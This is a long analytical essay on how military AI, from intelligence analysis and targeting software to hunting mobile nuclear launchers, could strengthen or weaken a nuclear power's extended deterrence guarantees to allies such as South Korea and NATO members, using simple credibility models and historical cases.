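# How military AI could change the protection a nuclear great power gives its smaller allies

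## How a nuclear guarantee works, and where AI enters it

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it gained. A state can threaten punishment, such as destroying the attacker's cities, or it can build defences strong enough that the attack would fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Most states try to deter attacks only on themselves. A few nuclear powers also promise to fight for smaller states, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which is called extended deterrence. The United States has made this promise to the other members of NATO and to Japan, South Korea and Australia. The power that makes the promise is the guarantor, and the smaller state that relies on it is the ally.

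The enemy has to believe the promise enough to hold back, and the ally has to believe it enough to stake its survival on it. Convincing the ally is called assurance. The promise's credibility is how likely each of them thinks the guarantor is to fight.

The practice dates from the mid-1950s, when President Eisenhower proposed moving US nuclear weapons to Europe to deter a Soviet attack. By 1966 there were more than 7,000 of them in western Europe, according to *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Creedon, 2026), a history by a former senior official of the US nuclear weapons agency. Allied aircraft were to carry some of them in wartime, but all stayed under US command. The United States stationed its first nuclear weapons in South Korea in 1958, had about 1,000 there by the mid-1960s and withdrew the last hundred or so in 1991.

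American nuclear guarantees were meant to keep allies from building their own nuclear weapons as well as to prevent war. According to van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all considered or began nuclear weapons programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s, and American guarantees did much to dissuade them. Cha, Choi and Katz, in *The United States–Republic of Korea Alliance*, likewise write that the guarantee to South Korea is meant both to deter the North and to offer the South a credible alternative to building its own bomb.

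### Why the promise is hard to believe

A guarantor that keeps its promise to defend an ally may lose its own cities. This was a minor worry while the Soviet Union could not strike North America. It became a serious one in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed that Soviet rockets could reach the United States. Van Hooft points out that a war over an ally threatens the ally's existence and probably the attacker's too, while the guarantor is across an ocean and could save itself by staying out.

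Charles de Gaulle, the president of France, doubted the American guarantee, and his doubt is usually summarized as whether an American president would trade New York for Paris. President Kennedy discussed the alliance with him in Paris in the early summer of 1961. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), Kennedy asked how to make NATO stronger, or what the allies might prefer to it, and de Gaulle replied that he wanted to discuss the matter with the utmost frankness. France had tested its first nuclear weapon the year before, and in 1966 de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's integrated command. Ford (2026), in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, calls the European version of the question, whether Washington would risk an American city to save a European one, impolite but useful.

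Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, thought American retaliation needed to be only 5 per cent credible to deter the Russians, but 95 per cent credible to reassure the Europeans. Analysts still often cite the remark, but *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) disputes it and argues that deterrence itself deserves the attention.

### The arithmetic behind Healey's remark

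A very simple model produces both of Healey's figures, which were not measurements, and shows what they depend on. The numbers below are illustrative, chosen to match his remark.

Take the attacker. It gains G if it attacks the ally and the guarantor stays out. It loses P if the guarantor fights. Let c be the credibility of the guarantee, so that the attacker expects the guarantor to fight with probability c. An attack is then worth (1 − c)G − cP to the attacker, and this falls below zero once

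c > G / (G + P).

If an attacker would lose 19 times as much in a war with the guarantor as the prize is worth, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. Nuclear war is so destructive that a small chance of it outweighs a large prize. But the threshold rises as the loss shrinks relative to the prize. If the attacker would lose only four times what the prize is worth, the guarantee needs 20 per cent credibility to deter, and if the loss and the prize are equal, it needs 50 per cent. An enemy who wants the territory badly, or who expects any war over it to stay small, is harder to deter than the Russians Healey had in mind, which is one way his critics could be right.

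The ally faces a different choice. It can rely on the guarantee, and lose L if the guarantor abandons it. Or it can arm itself at a cost K, which covers the weapons and also the sanctions, the broken treaties and the danger of an attack while the programme is under way. Relying on the guarantor carries an expected loss of (1 − c)L. The ally is content to rely on it when that loss is smaller than K, that is, once

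c > 1 − K/L.

With K at 5 and L at 100, the threshold is 95 per cent. The ally tolerates very little doubt because abandonment would be a catastrophe, while arming would cost it far less. If K rises to 20, the threshold falls to 80 per cent and the ally tolerates much more doubt. An ally's demand for reassurance thus depends on how costly its alternatives are as well as how frightened it is.

This calculation treats the attack as certain to come. If the ally puts the chance of an attack at q, its threshold becomes 1 − K/(qL). An ally that sees an even chance of attack needs 90 per cent credibility, and one that sees a chance of one in ten needs only 50. At one in twenty any guarantee will do, since the ally would lose no more on average from certain abandonment than from arming. And if 5 per cent credibility is enough to deter the enemy, the attack should not come at all, so an ally that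 trusted deterrence to work would need little more than 5 per cent itself. Healey's gap between 5 and 95 per cent therefore exists only if the ally judges the guarantee by what would happen once deterrence had failed, or doubts that the enemy will calculate correctly. Both are sensible assumptions for a defence ministry to make.

So far c has come from nowhere. In fact the guarantor cannot simply choose it. When the moment comes, the guarantor will fight if

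V + R > D,

where V is what the ally is worth to it, R is what its reputation would suffer if it stayed out, and D is the damage it expects to its own homeland. Outsiders cannot see these quantities exactly. Credibility is the probability they put on the inequality being true.

Suppose V + R is 50, and outsiders think D is equally likely to be any value from 40 to 140. They will then see a 10 per cent chance that the guarantor would fight. That is double the 5 per cent that deters Healey's attacker, but far below the 95 per cent that reassures the ally. To reach 95 per cent, the guarantor would have to raise V + R to 135 or reduce D. If missile defences and attacks on enemy launchers lowered every value in D's range by 40, credibility would rise to 50 per cent, which is still too low for the ally.

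Van Hooft describes three remedies that the United States has tried over the decades, and they fit these terms fairly well. Washington stationed thousands of troops on allied soil so that an attack on the ally would kill Americans, which raises V and R together. It acquired superior conventional forces and smaller nuclear weapons to give a president options between surrender and a suicidal nuclear exchange, which lowers D early in a war. It also pursued damage limitation, meaning the ability to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before launch or intercept them afterwards. All three had drawbacks. Damage limitation in particular threatens an enemy's ability to retaliate, and van Hooft counts new Chinese and Russian delivery systems among the results.

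R is the most disputed term. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005) the political scientist Daryl Press argued that leaders in a crisis judge an opponent by its present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it has kept its word. If he is right, R is small and a guarantor gains little by fighting for one ally in order to impress the others, but governments have rarely acted as though they believed this.

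### Abandonment, entrapment and the pressure to strike first

Making a guarantee more credible does not always make it more welcome. In 1984 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what he called the security dilemma in alliance politics. Each member of an alliance fears abandonment, in which its partner fails to help when help is due, and entrapment, in which its partner drags it into a war over interests it does not share. Reducing one risk increases the other. A state that binds itself closely to its partner is less likely to be abandoned, but it is also less able to hold the partner back, since the partner now knows that support will come anyway. Loosening the tie has the opposite effects. Snyder thought the balance depended mainly on which partner needed the alliance more, how explicit the commitment was, how far the partners' interests in the dispute overlapped, and how each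 had behaved before.

Allies fear both abandonment and entrapment, although people often assume that entrapment worries only the guarantor. During the Cold War, in van Hooft's account, Europeans swung between the fear that the United States would desert them and the fear that it would fight a nuclear war confined to Europe. Both dangers arose again in 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran without notifying America's other allies. Washington then rebuked those allies for not sending their navies to the Persian Gulf and threatened to leave NATO, using the threat of abandonment to push them into something very like entrapment.

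Unlike Snyder's dilemma, which concerns partners, crisis stability concerns enemies. It exists when neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis, and it can fail even when nobody wants a war. Suppose a state expects to lose A in a war it starts, B in a war the enemy starts, and nothing if peace holds. If it thinks the enemy will strike with probability p, waiting carries an expected loss of pB, so striking first becomes the better choice once p exceeds A/B. If A is 60 and B is 100, the state must be more than 60 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If better sensors let it destroy most of the enemy's missiles in its first strike, so that A drops to 20, the threshold drops to 20 per cent.

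The enemy can make the same calculation. It knows that its missiles are now vulnerable, so its own B has gone up and it has more reason to fire early. The economist Thomas Schelling called the resulting spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The capability helps the ally by lowering D, which makes the guarantor more likely to fight for it, but also endangers the ally by lowering A, which makes a war on its territory more likely to begin.

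### Where the American guarantees stand

The main public statement of US defence policy is the *2026 National Defense Strategy*, issued by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) and dated 23 January 2026. Specialists disagree about what it commits the United States to. According to van Hooft, it keeps extended nuclear deterrence for NATO while leaving conventional defence to the Europeans. Creedon finds "basically nothing" in it about extended nuclear deterrence and assurance, though she notes a brief reference to the subject in connection with NATO.

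The sceptical reading is correct about the wording. The document does not use the terms "extended deterrence" or "nuclear umbrella". Its nuclear policy takes up what the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls "a handful of sentences", all under the heading of defending the US homeland. The document promises a modern arsenal to meet threats to "our country" and declares that the United States will never be left open to nuclear blackmail. No sentence extends that protection to anyone else. The word "guarantee" is used about access to Greenland, the Panama Canal and the Gulf of America.

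In Europe's case, the more hopeful reading rests on the word "conventional". NATO allies are to take "primary responsibility for Europe's conventional defense", with "critical but more limited" American support. If Europeans are taking over only conventional defence, the United States presumably keeps its nuclear role. Creedon thinks the passage can be read this way, and three weeks later a senior official confirmed it. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of war for policy, told NATO's defence ministers on 12 February: "We will continue to provide the U.S. extended nuclear deterrent". Van Hooft cites that speech alongside the strategy, which probably explains much of the disagreement, since the pledge comes from Colby and not from the strategy itself. Another passage in the strategy omits the word "conventional" and gives allies in Europe, the Middle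 East and Korea primary responsibility for "their own defense".

The strategy describes South Korea as "capable of taking primary responsibility for deterring North Korea", with critical but more limited US support. It does not limit that responsibility to conventional deterrence. Read literally, this includes deterring a nuclear attack, which a country without nuclear weapons is poorly placed to do. The same document states that North Korean missiles can hit South Korea and Japan with nuclear warheads. Creedon hopes that the literal reading is mistaken and that nobody in Seoul takes it as an invitation to build a bomb. The wording may be no more than loose drafting, but the document also omits the Nuclear Consultative Group, the forum in which the US and South Korean governments discuss nuclear planning, and a sentence about it would have settled the matter.

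South Korean and foreign reporters read the passage mainly as news about troops. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Pentagon foresees 'more limited' role in deterring North Korea*, thought it could lead to cuts in the 28,500 US troops in South Korea. The Korea Times (2026) expected it to speed up talks on using those troops elsewhere in the region and on handing wartime command of South Korean forces to Seoul. In the model, fewer American troops lower V and R, regardless of nuclear policy.

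Clarification is unlikely to come from a Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which past administrations set out their nuclear policy, because Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Pentagon has no plans to produce one. Creedon has heard that the classified version of the strategy may contain more on nuclear matters, but a classified text does little to reassure allies who can't read it. The weapons programmes are somewhat more encouraging for allies. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* describes a more flexible arsenal as a priority of the administration, and a guarantor needs smaller, more flexible options to act on an ally's behalf without resorting to all-out nuclear war. One such weapon, a nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, is due by 2032, and Creedon takes it as a sign that the US will maintain its nuclear umbrella over Asia.

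American signals to Europe have been mixed since the spring. In August Colby returned to NATO to explain a review of American forces on the continent. In *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, he spoke at length about European responsibility for conventional defence, under the label "NATO 3.0", but did not mention the nuclear guarantee. He told the allies that the change did not mean "a return to an idle reassurance of the past". European governments had feared that Washington would cut as many as 25,000 of the roughly 80,000 US troops in Europe. By mid-November unnamed sources expected a cut of about 5,000, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). The review has since missed its deadline.

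On 20 November, three Russian cruise missiles came down in south-eastern Poland, about 35 kilometres from an exercise by European troops. Prime Minister Donald Tusk called it a probable provocation. Tucker (2026), in *Europeans, with Ukraine's help, brace for more Russian attacks*, reports that President Trump played the incident down. Poland wants to shoot down approaching missiles while they are still over Ukraine, but NATO acts by unanimity, and ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) quotes its secretary-general, Mark Rutte, as saying that "there is no consensus on this". Healey's 5 per cent does not apply here because it depends on a punishment 19 times as large as the prize, and nobody expects the United States to start a major war over three missiles that fell in the countryside. A guarantee can therefore deter an invasion but fail to deter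 smaller attacks.

These statements are uncertain evidence about c. Freedman, a British historian of strategy, observed in 2025 that European governments choose to take Trump's reassuring remarks literally, though they know the remarks are a poor guide to what he would do in a crisis. The same problem existed with every president, to a lesser degree. Meanwhile, the allies are considering alternatives. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopt "forward deterrence", under which allied countries could join French nuclear exercises and temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft. South Korean politicians openly discuss acquiring their own nuclear weapons. Allies in both regions are also buying large numbers of conventional precision missiles, purchases that van Hooft considers the most concrete result so far of their doubts about Washington.

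### What military AI does at present

The National Defense Strategy mentions AI once, as something for the arms industry to adopt. The armed forces use it much more widely. To analyze a nuclear guarantee, it helps to sort these systems by the job they do, because different jobs affect different terms of the model.

The oldest large-scale use of military AI is intelligence analysis. Satellites, drones and intercepted signals yield far more material than people can review, so software picks out the vehicles, ships or conversations that people should check. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to do this with drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which combines many kinds of data on one map. As of 2026, the US military uses such software routinely. NATO's command bought a version of Maven in 2025, which adds to Europe's reliance on American software.

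Targeting goes a step further, because a decision-support system nominates things or people to attack, ranks them, and may match each with a weapon. A human commander then approves or refuses. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, acknowledged in 2024 that machine-learning software had helped to find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Israel used such systems in Gaza on a much larger scale. In the 2026 war against Iran, Central Command counted more than 1,000 targets struck in the first day. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that AI tools were sifting through data in seconds, work that had once taken hours or days, and that humans still made the final decision on what to shoot. The count does not show how many of the targets came from software, or how closely anyone examined them. The war is good evidence that these tools speed up a large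 air campaign, but because Iran had no nuclear weapons, it is very poor evidence of how a nuclear-armed enemy would react to them.

Command support covers the work of a headquarters, such as drafting plans, comparing courses of action, moving supplies and running war games. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have brought AI into this area more recently. In 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a planning system intended first for the US commands in the Pacific and Europe, the two that would have to carry out the guarantees. There is little public evidence of how well such systems perform in a real crisis.

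The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Simple versions are decades old. Ship and air defences can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and Israel's Harpy drone has hunted radar transmitters since the 1990s. In a limited form that the war in Ukraine has made common, a pilot chooses the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch after jamming has cut the radio link. Weapons that roam widely and choose among many kinds of target on their own remain much rarer.

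Each of these can strengthen the guarantee in some ways and weaken it in others. Better intelligence analysis might find an enemy's missile launchers, which would lower D and raise credibility but also make the enemy more anxious to fire before it loses them. Targeting software makes an ally's conventional missiles more useful, which gives the ally a cheaper alternative to relying on the guarantor. If K fell from 5 to 2 and those missiles protected the ally as fully as nuclear weapons would, which is doubtful, the ally would want 98 per cent credibility instead of 95. The missiles would also give the guarantor a new reason to fear entrapment. Command software could shorten the time the two governments have to agree on anything. The effect on D has the longest history, because the United States was trying to find and destroy other countries' nuclear weapons long before it had AI to help.

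## Finding the enemy's nuclear weapons: would a safer guarantor be more credible?

Strategists call attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces counterforce, and before AI the American record at it was uneven. In parts of the Cold War the US Navy followed Soviet missile submarines far better than most people realized. The boats were noisy, and many had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. But in Iraq in 1991, the American-led coalition controlled the sky and still struggled to find mobile missile launchers. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology has since made nuclear forces easier to find and destroy.

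States protect nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, by hiding or moving them, and by building a lot of them. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which summarises its authors' own work, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent now. Arsenals also shrank after the Cold War, which left fewer targets. Concealment is now the main obstacle, and most of the hopes for AI concern finding concealed weapons.

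A guarantor will fight for an ally if V + R > D, where D is the damage it expects at home. If Press was right in his earlier book that reputation counts for little, a guarantor has few ways to make itself more credible except by reducing D. Vipin Narang, who ran nuclear deterrence policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, similarly argued on the ChinaTalk podcast in 2025 that extended deterrence works only if the United States can sharply limit the damage Russia or China could do both to the ally and to the American homeland. He said allies did not question the American weapons and plans for doing this, but had begun to doubt the political will to use them, a doubt that better sensors will not remove.

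Critics reply that counterforce provokes arms races. Lieber and Press accept this, but they think restraint would gain the United States little, because it will keep buying sensors and precise weapons for conventional war, and these can also find and destroy nuclear launchers. AI strengthens their argument. The Pentagon bought the Maven Smart System to run conventional campaigns, but Chinese planners cannot safely rule out its use against nuclear missiles carried on trucks.

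### From a satellite image to a strike

The usual target in these discussions is the road-mobile launcher, a large truck that carries a nuclear missile and drives from one hiding place to another. Russia, China and North Korea all have them. To destroy one, an attacker has to detect it, recognize it, work out where it is going and get a weapon there before it moves on.

Finding launchers means combining several kinds of weak evidence. Radar satellites, unlike ordinary satellite cameras, can see through cloud, but their images are harder to read. Intercepted radio signals may place a unit in a certain valley without identifying individual vehicles. In an 80,000 Hours interview published in March 2026, the technology and national security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data on launchers than human analysts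 can read, so the first use of AI is to read it.

Recognition is a familiar task for machine learning. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so photographs for training the software are plentiful, though pictures of launchers under netting in a forest are presumably scarcer. Launchers are also rare, so even accurate software can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 40 launchers are hidden among 100,000 trucks of similar size, and the software flags every launcher but also 1 per cent of the ordinary trucks. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 26 will be a launcher. The other sources have to rule out the false alarms, which is why analysts put so much weight on combining sources.

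Prediction matters because the target moves. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is only about 79 square kilometres. In most unclassified models, according to Winter-Levy, the attacker covers the whole area with nuclear warheads. If each warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres, an attack after half an hour requires about 36 warheads per launcher. Destroying 40 launchers would then take 1,440 warheads, nearly all of the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States. If the attack came after five minutes, 40 warheads might be enough. Roads, rivers and the unit's past habits narrow the area further, and software that learns those habits could narrow it considerably.

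The last step is sending the target's location to a weapon in time to hit it. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to Russia or China, so the target has that long to move unless the attacker can redirect the missile in flight or has a weapon waiting nearby. Faster software does not shorten the flight, but it does help aircraft, drones and short-range missiles already close to the target, and these mostly operate from allied territory.

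Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. Software could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to steel hulls, and satellite radar used to look for faint wakes on the surface. Winter-Levy considers this possible in principle, but he cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least 20 years. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical grounds for thinking American submarines vulnerable. Their objection is a good one, but it concerns the guarantor's own submarines and doesn't establish whether Chinese or North Korean launchers are safe.

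The war with Iran offers some evidence on the whole sequence. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with the help of AI, struck 13,000 targets in the first month. Yet the United States estimated in November that Iran held 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its pre-war stock, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *The intelligence assessment that contradicts the declarations of "destruction"* (Ben Ari, 2026). The estimate is at best a rough guide, since it counts missiles and not launchers, and Iran has been rearming. Nobody tried to destroy the whole force in an hour, either. Even so, hitting targets quickly is clearly different from hitting all of them, which a disarming strike must do. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of the strikes for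 victory.

### Forty launchers

A simple calculation shows how much completeness matters. In it, an enemy has 40 launchers, each with one nuclear missile that can reach the guarantor's homeland. The guarantor strikes first, the enemy fires every missile that survives, and missile defences stop half of them. These figures are illustrative, and the last probably overstates how well the defences would work. The calculation assumes for now that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'.

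| Launchers destroyed first | Missiles fired, on average | Missiles that arrive, on average | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | almost 100% |
| 70% | 12 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 90% | 4 | 2 | 87% |
| 97% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 45% |

The final column is calculated from the chance that a given missile gets through. If the strike destroys 97 per cent of the launchers, each launcher has a 3 per cent chance of surviving, and its missile then has an even chance of passing the defences, so the chance that a given missile arrives is 1.5 per cent. The chance that all 40 fail is 0.985 to the power of 40, or about 55 per cent, so the chance that at least one arrives is about 45 per cent. To reduce that to 5 per cent, the strike would have to destroy about 99.75 per cent of the launchers.

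This table supports arguments both for and against damage limitation. Destroying 97 per cent of the enemy's launchers reduces the average number of nuclear explosions in the guarantor's cities from 20 to 0.6, and a president would surely prefer the lower figure. But the president would still run an almost even risk of losing a city, while the alternative to fighting for the ally is usually staying out, which keeps the expected number of explosions close to zero. The case for striking is much better once the enemy has begun to use nuclear weapons, because staying out is no longer safe either.

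The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the searches miss launchers independently of one another. A planner might reach 97 per cent by searching in three separate ways, each of which misses 30 per cent of the launchers. If the misses are unrelated, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, of the launchers escape all three searches. But suppose all three depend on software trained on the same photographs, and the enemy has found a kind of netting that defeats it. Then the second and third searches miss the same launchers as the first, so the strike destroys only 70 per cent of them and six missiles arrive.

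Shared errors also make the worst outcomes far more likely, even if the average stays the same. If the system usually destroys 99 per cent of the launchers, but one time in 20 the enemy deceives it and it destroys only 59 per cent, the average is still 97 per cent. The chance that at least one missile arrives falls to about 22 per cent, because the system usually does better than that average. But the chance that six or more arrive rises from about 3 in 100,000 to about 4 in 100. Nobody can measure that one-in-20 risk in advance, since an attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike on the real target.

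### Hiding, building more and firing early

Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation makes the fullest case that AI will not expose nuclear forces in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a sympathetic review, divides his argument into two parts. First, sensors can be wrong and enemies lie, so an analyst needs some theory of which data to ignore. More data cannot supply that theory, because the new data may be false too. Second, the difficulty of combining observations into one consistent picture of a battlefield grows, in the worst case, faster than any computer can keep up with.

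The second part is weaker than it looks. Lin acknowledges that the mathematical result covers only the worst case and that an approximate answer often takes far less computing. A search for a few dozen trucks on a known road network may be far easier than the worst case.

Deception is a more serious difficulty. The hider knows its own launchers better than the hunter does and can test nets, decoys and false radio traffic against its own sensors until something works. The hunter learns only in war whether it has been fooled. Geist expects AI to help the hider more than the hunter, through what he calls fog-of-war machines. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review of the book, describes these as whole systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. Cheap decoys help too. Three convincing ones for each real launcher would turn 40 launchers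 into 160 apparent targets. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that Russian and Ukrainian troops have both used large numbers of decoys to draw fire, though it is easier to draw a drone strike at the front with a dummy than to keep one convincing through weeks of study by satellite.

Geist's argument depends on the hider keeping up. The Soviet navy failed to do so for some years, which left its submarines exposed. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* forecasts, by contrast, that a wide enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s. Lalwani, who generally expects deterrence to survive, agrees that very sudden progress could change her conclusion. But the hider does not need equally good AI, since it can use simple measures such as netting over a road. It also only needs to leave the attacker in doubt, which is easier than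 staying hidden.

An enemy that loses confidence in its ability to hide its weapons can build more of them. In the example, a force of 40 launchers delivers six missiles after losing 70 per cent. To deliver six, the enemy needs 120 launchers if it loses 90 per cent, and 400 if it loses 97 per cent. It could also put several warheads on each missile, as the superpowers did when they feared each other's missile defences. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (FPRI, 2020), Paul Bracken expects larger arsenals for this reason, and adds that China and Russia, like the United States, are investing heavily in finding mobile missiles.

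The enemy can also fire before the strike lands. If all 40 launchers fire on warning, 20 missiles arrive, and the guarantor's excellent sensors have increased its losses. This is a simple case of crisis instability. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, says some analysts fear that small nuclear states will "go early and go massively" rather than lose their weapons. The enemy could respond more mildly by sending its launchers out of their garages at the first sign of trouble, but that puts nuclear weapons on public roads in a crisis, and the guarantor may mistake it for preparation to attack.

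The enemy can also search for the guarantor's forces, and many of the guarantor's sensors and short-range weapons are within reach on allied soil. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* that Iran hit radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at American bases in five Gulf states in the first weeks of the 2026 war. Iran hardly needed AI to find large bases that had been in the same place for decades, but AI would make more difference against ships, dispersed aircraft and mobile air defences. American losses have already affected the hosts. According to Ben Ari, the United States moved some military assets to Israel because they would be safer there. When the United States withdraws forces to protect them, it also removes the Americans whose presence made its promise believable. Chinese analysts have also discussed using groups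 of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines through narrow passages, according to the Modern War Institute.

### North Korea is a different problem from Russia and China

The 40 launchers in the example resemble a North Korean force much more than a Russian one. If a major power had 1,500 warheads that could reach the United States, and a first strike destroyed 97 per cent of them and defences stopped half of the rest, about 22 would still arrive. Winter-Levy says a single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so one missed submarine could do far more damage. The assumption about defences is also unrealistic at this scale. The United States had 44 interceptors for long-range missiles in 2020. Winter-Levy says a system now under discussion could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

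China's position is between the two and moving closer to Russia's. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) estimates that China had about 350 deliverable warheads in 2023. Under the same assumptions, about five would get through. The Pentagon was then projecting at least 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, which would bring the number getting through back to 22. Chinese specialists have long worried about this vulnerability. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) doubted that a proposed American radar-satellite system could follow China's mobile missiles continuously, but concluded that the American arsenal was so large that it might destroy them anyway. China's expansion probably has several causes, but it is what one would expect if its government had read the American literature on counterforce.

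Lieber and Press think the threat of a disarming strike is probably the best way to deter nuclear attacks by regional enemies such as North Korea. To deter Russia or China from destroying American cities, they would rather threaten to destroy Russian or Chinese cities in return. That threat is easy to believe after an attack on the United States, but an attack on Poland would raise de Gaulle's doubt that America would risk its own cities for an ally's. Getting better at finding launchers does little to remove that doubt.

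The guarantee may gain more against North Korea, though a strike would be difficult. Daily NK's *Why a strike on North Korea's nuclear sites is a last resort* contrasts the country with Iran because North Korea's nuclear facilities are spread over several underground sites and it already has nuclear weapons to retaliate with. North Korea also has far fewer means than Russia or China of detecting an incoming attack, so it may have to guess, and a frightened government with 40 launchers could guess wrongly. The table also leaves out the ally. Many North Korean missiles cannot reach the United States but can reach Seoul or Tokyo, so a strike that made Los Angeles fairly safe could leave South Korea facing the remaining short-range missiles.

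### A capability that is hard to show

A guarantor's ability to find launchers adds to deterrence only if the enemy believes in it, and reassures an ally only if the ally does. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) offers several relevant propositions that still need to be tested. She stresses that AI will not have a single effect on deterrence.

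Lonergan is fairly hopeful about precision. Wars often begin because governments misjudge each other's strength or intentions. If AI helps a state judge them better, deterrence should be steadier, provided that the software is reliable and its data are not badly biased. A guarantor that could see that North Korean launchers were leaving their garages for a routine exercise would be less likely to panic. But it could also use that information to target the launchers. North Korea cannot tell which use the Americans intend, so it may find the information alarming even if it calms them.

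Lalwani argues that AI's opacity weakens deterrence. Even the engineers who build a modern AI model often cannot reconstruct how it reached a particular answer, and companies keep their models and training data private. She expects that a president would have some doubt if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. That doubt directly affects D, because a president who only half-trusts the 97 per cent figure must plan for a lower one. In the context of conventional war, the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* similarly warns that analysts still have to know when to question a machine's recommendation.

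Secrecy may be the hardest of these problems for an alliance. States usually deter by showing what they can do, as when bombers fly over the Korean peninsula after a North Korean missile test. Lonergan argues that such displays are especially difficult with AI capabilities because states have an incentive to keep them secret. If the United States showed Pyongyang that it could track a certain launcher, the North Koreans would find out how and stop it. If it showed only Seoul, it would have to trust every South Korean official who saw the evidence to keep it secret. If it showed nobody, the capability might save American lives in a war but would not help prevent one or reassure anyone beforehand. The guarantor's private estimate of D could therefore fall a long way without making its guarantee more credible.

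Lonergan also repeats Schelling's point that a threat deters only if the enemy expects to be spared when it complies. She applies it to speed and autonomy, since an enemy may doubt that anyone could halt a very fast or automatic punishment. It applies at least as well to hunting for launchers, because North Korea gains little from restraint if it believes that the United States may disarm it anyway.

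### What missile defence did for allied confidence

No one has surveyed allies on AI-assisted counterforce, but they have a long record of reacting to missile defence, the other main way of reducing D. American policy since 2002 has held that protecting the United States from missiles makes it a more dependable ally. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Watts 2020) tested this belief against the history and found mixed results.

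The clearest case is Sentinel, a system that the Johnson administration announced in September 1967 to protect only American territory from a small Chinese attack. Japan approved of it, and a vice-minister, Nobuhiko Ushiba, said in May that it would make the American deterrent more credible. In August he told the American ambassador, "We believe your words", and said that repeated assurances mattered more than the system.

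Many western European governments took Sentinel as a sign that the United States might retreat behind its own defences. Helmut Schmidt, later the West German chancellor, feared that if both superpowers could protect themselves, each would care less about its allies. The Norwegian analyst Johan Holst thought that American defences alone might strengthen the guarantee, but that American and Soviet defences together might weaken it. Washington had also given Japanese officials detailed technical briefings, while most NATO governments heard about the decision only days before the announcement.

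The model can reproduce the European reaction. In the earlier example, cutting D by 40 raised credibility from 10 to 50 per cent. But if the guarantor buys a purely national shield, the ally may conclude that it matters less to the guarantor than it had thought. If it then lowers its estimate of V + R from 50 to 10, credibility falls back to 10 per cent, even though the guarantor is much safer.

Later cases fit this pattern fairly well. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed putting interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to stop future Iranian long-range missiles. This pleased the two hosts but not other NATO members, partly because the system could not protect the allies nearest to Iran. The Obama administration replaced it with a regional system that protected more of Europe, and most allies welcomed the change. Japan feared entrapment and at first insisted that its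 missile defences would work independently, but it later developed an interceptor jointly with the United States and shared radar data. Moorman, in *Assuring Allies and Partners*, studied South Korea, Japan and Poland and also concluded that missile defence can help to assure allies, but only under certain conditions.

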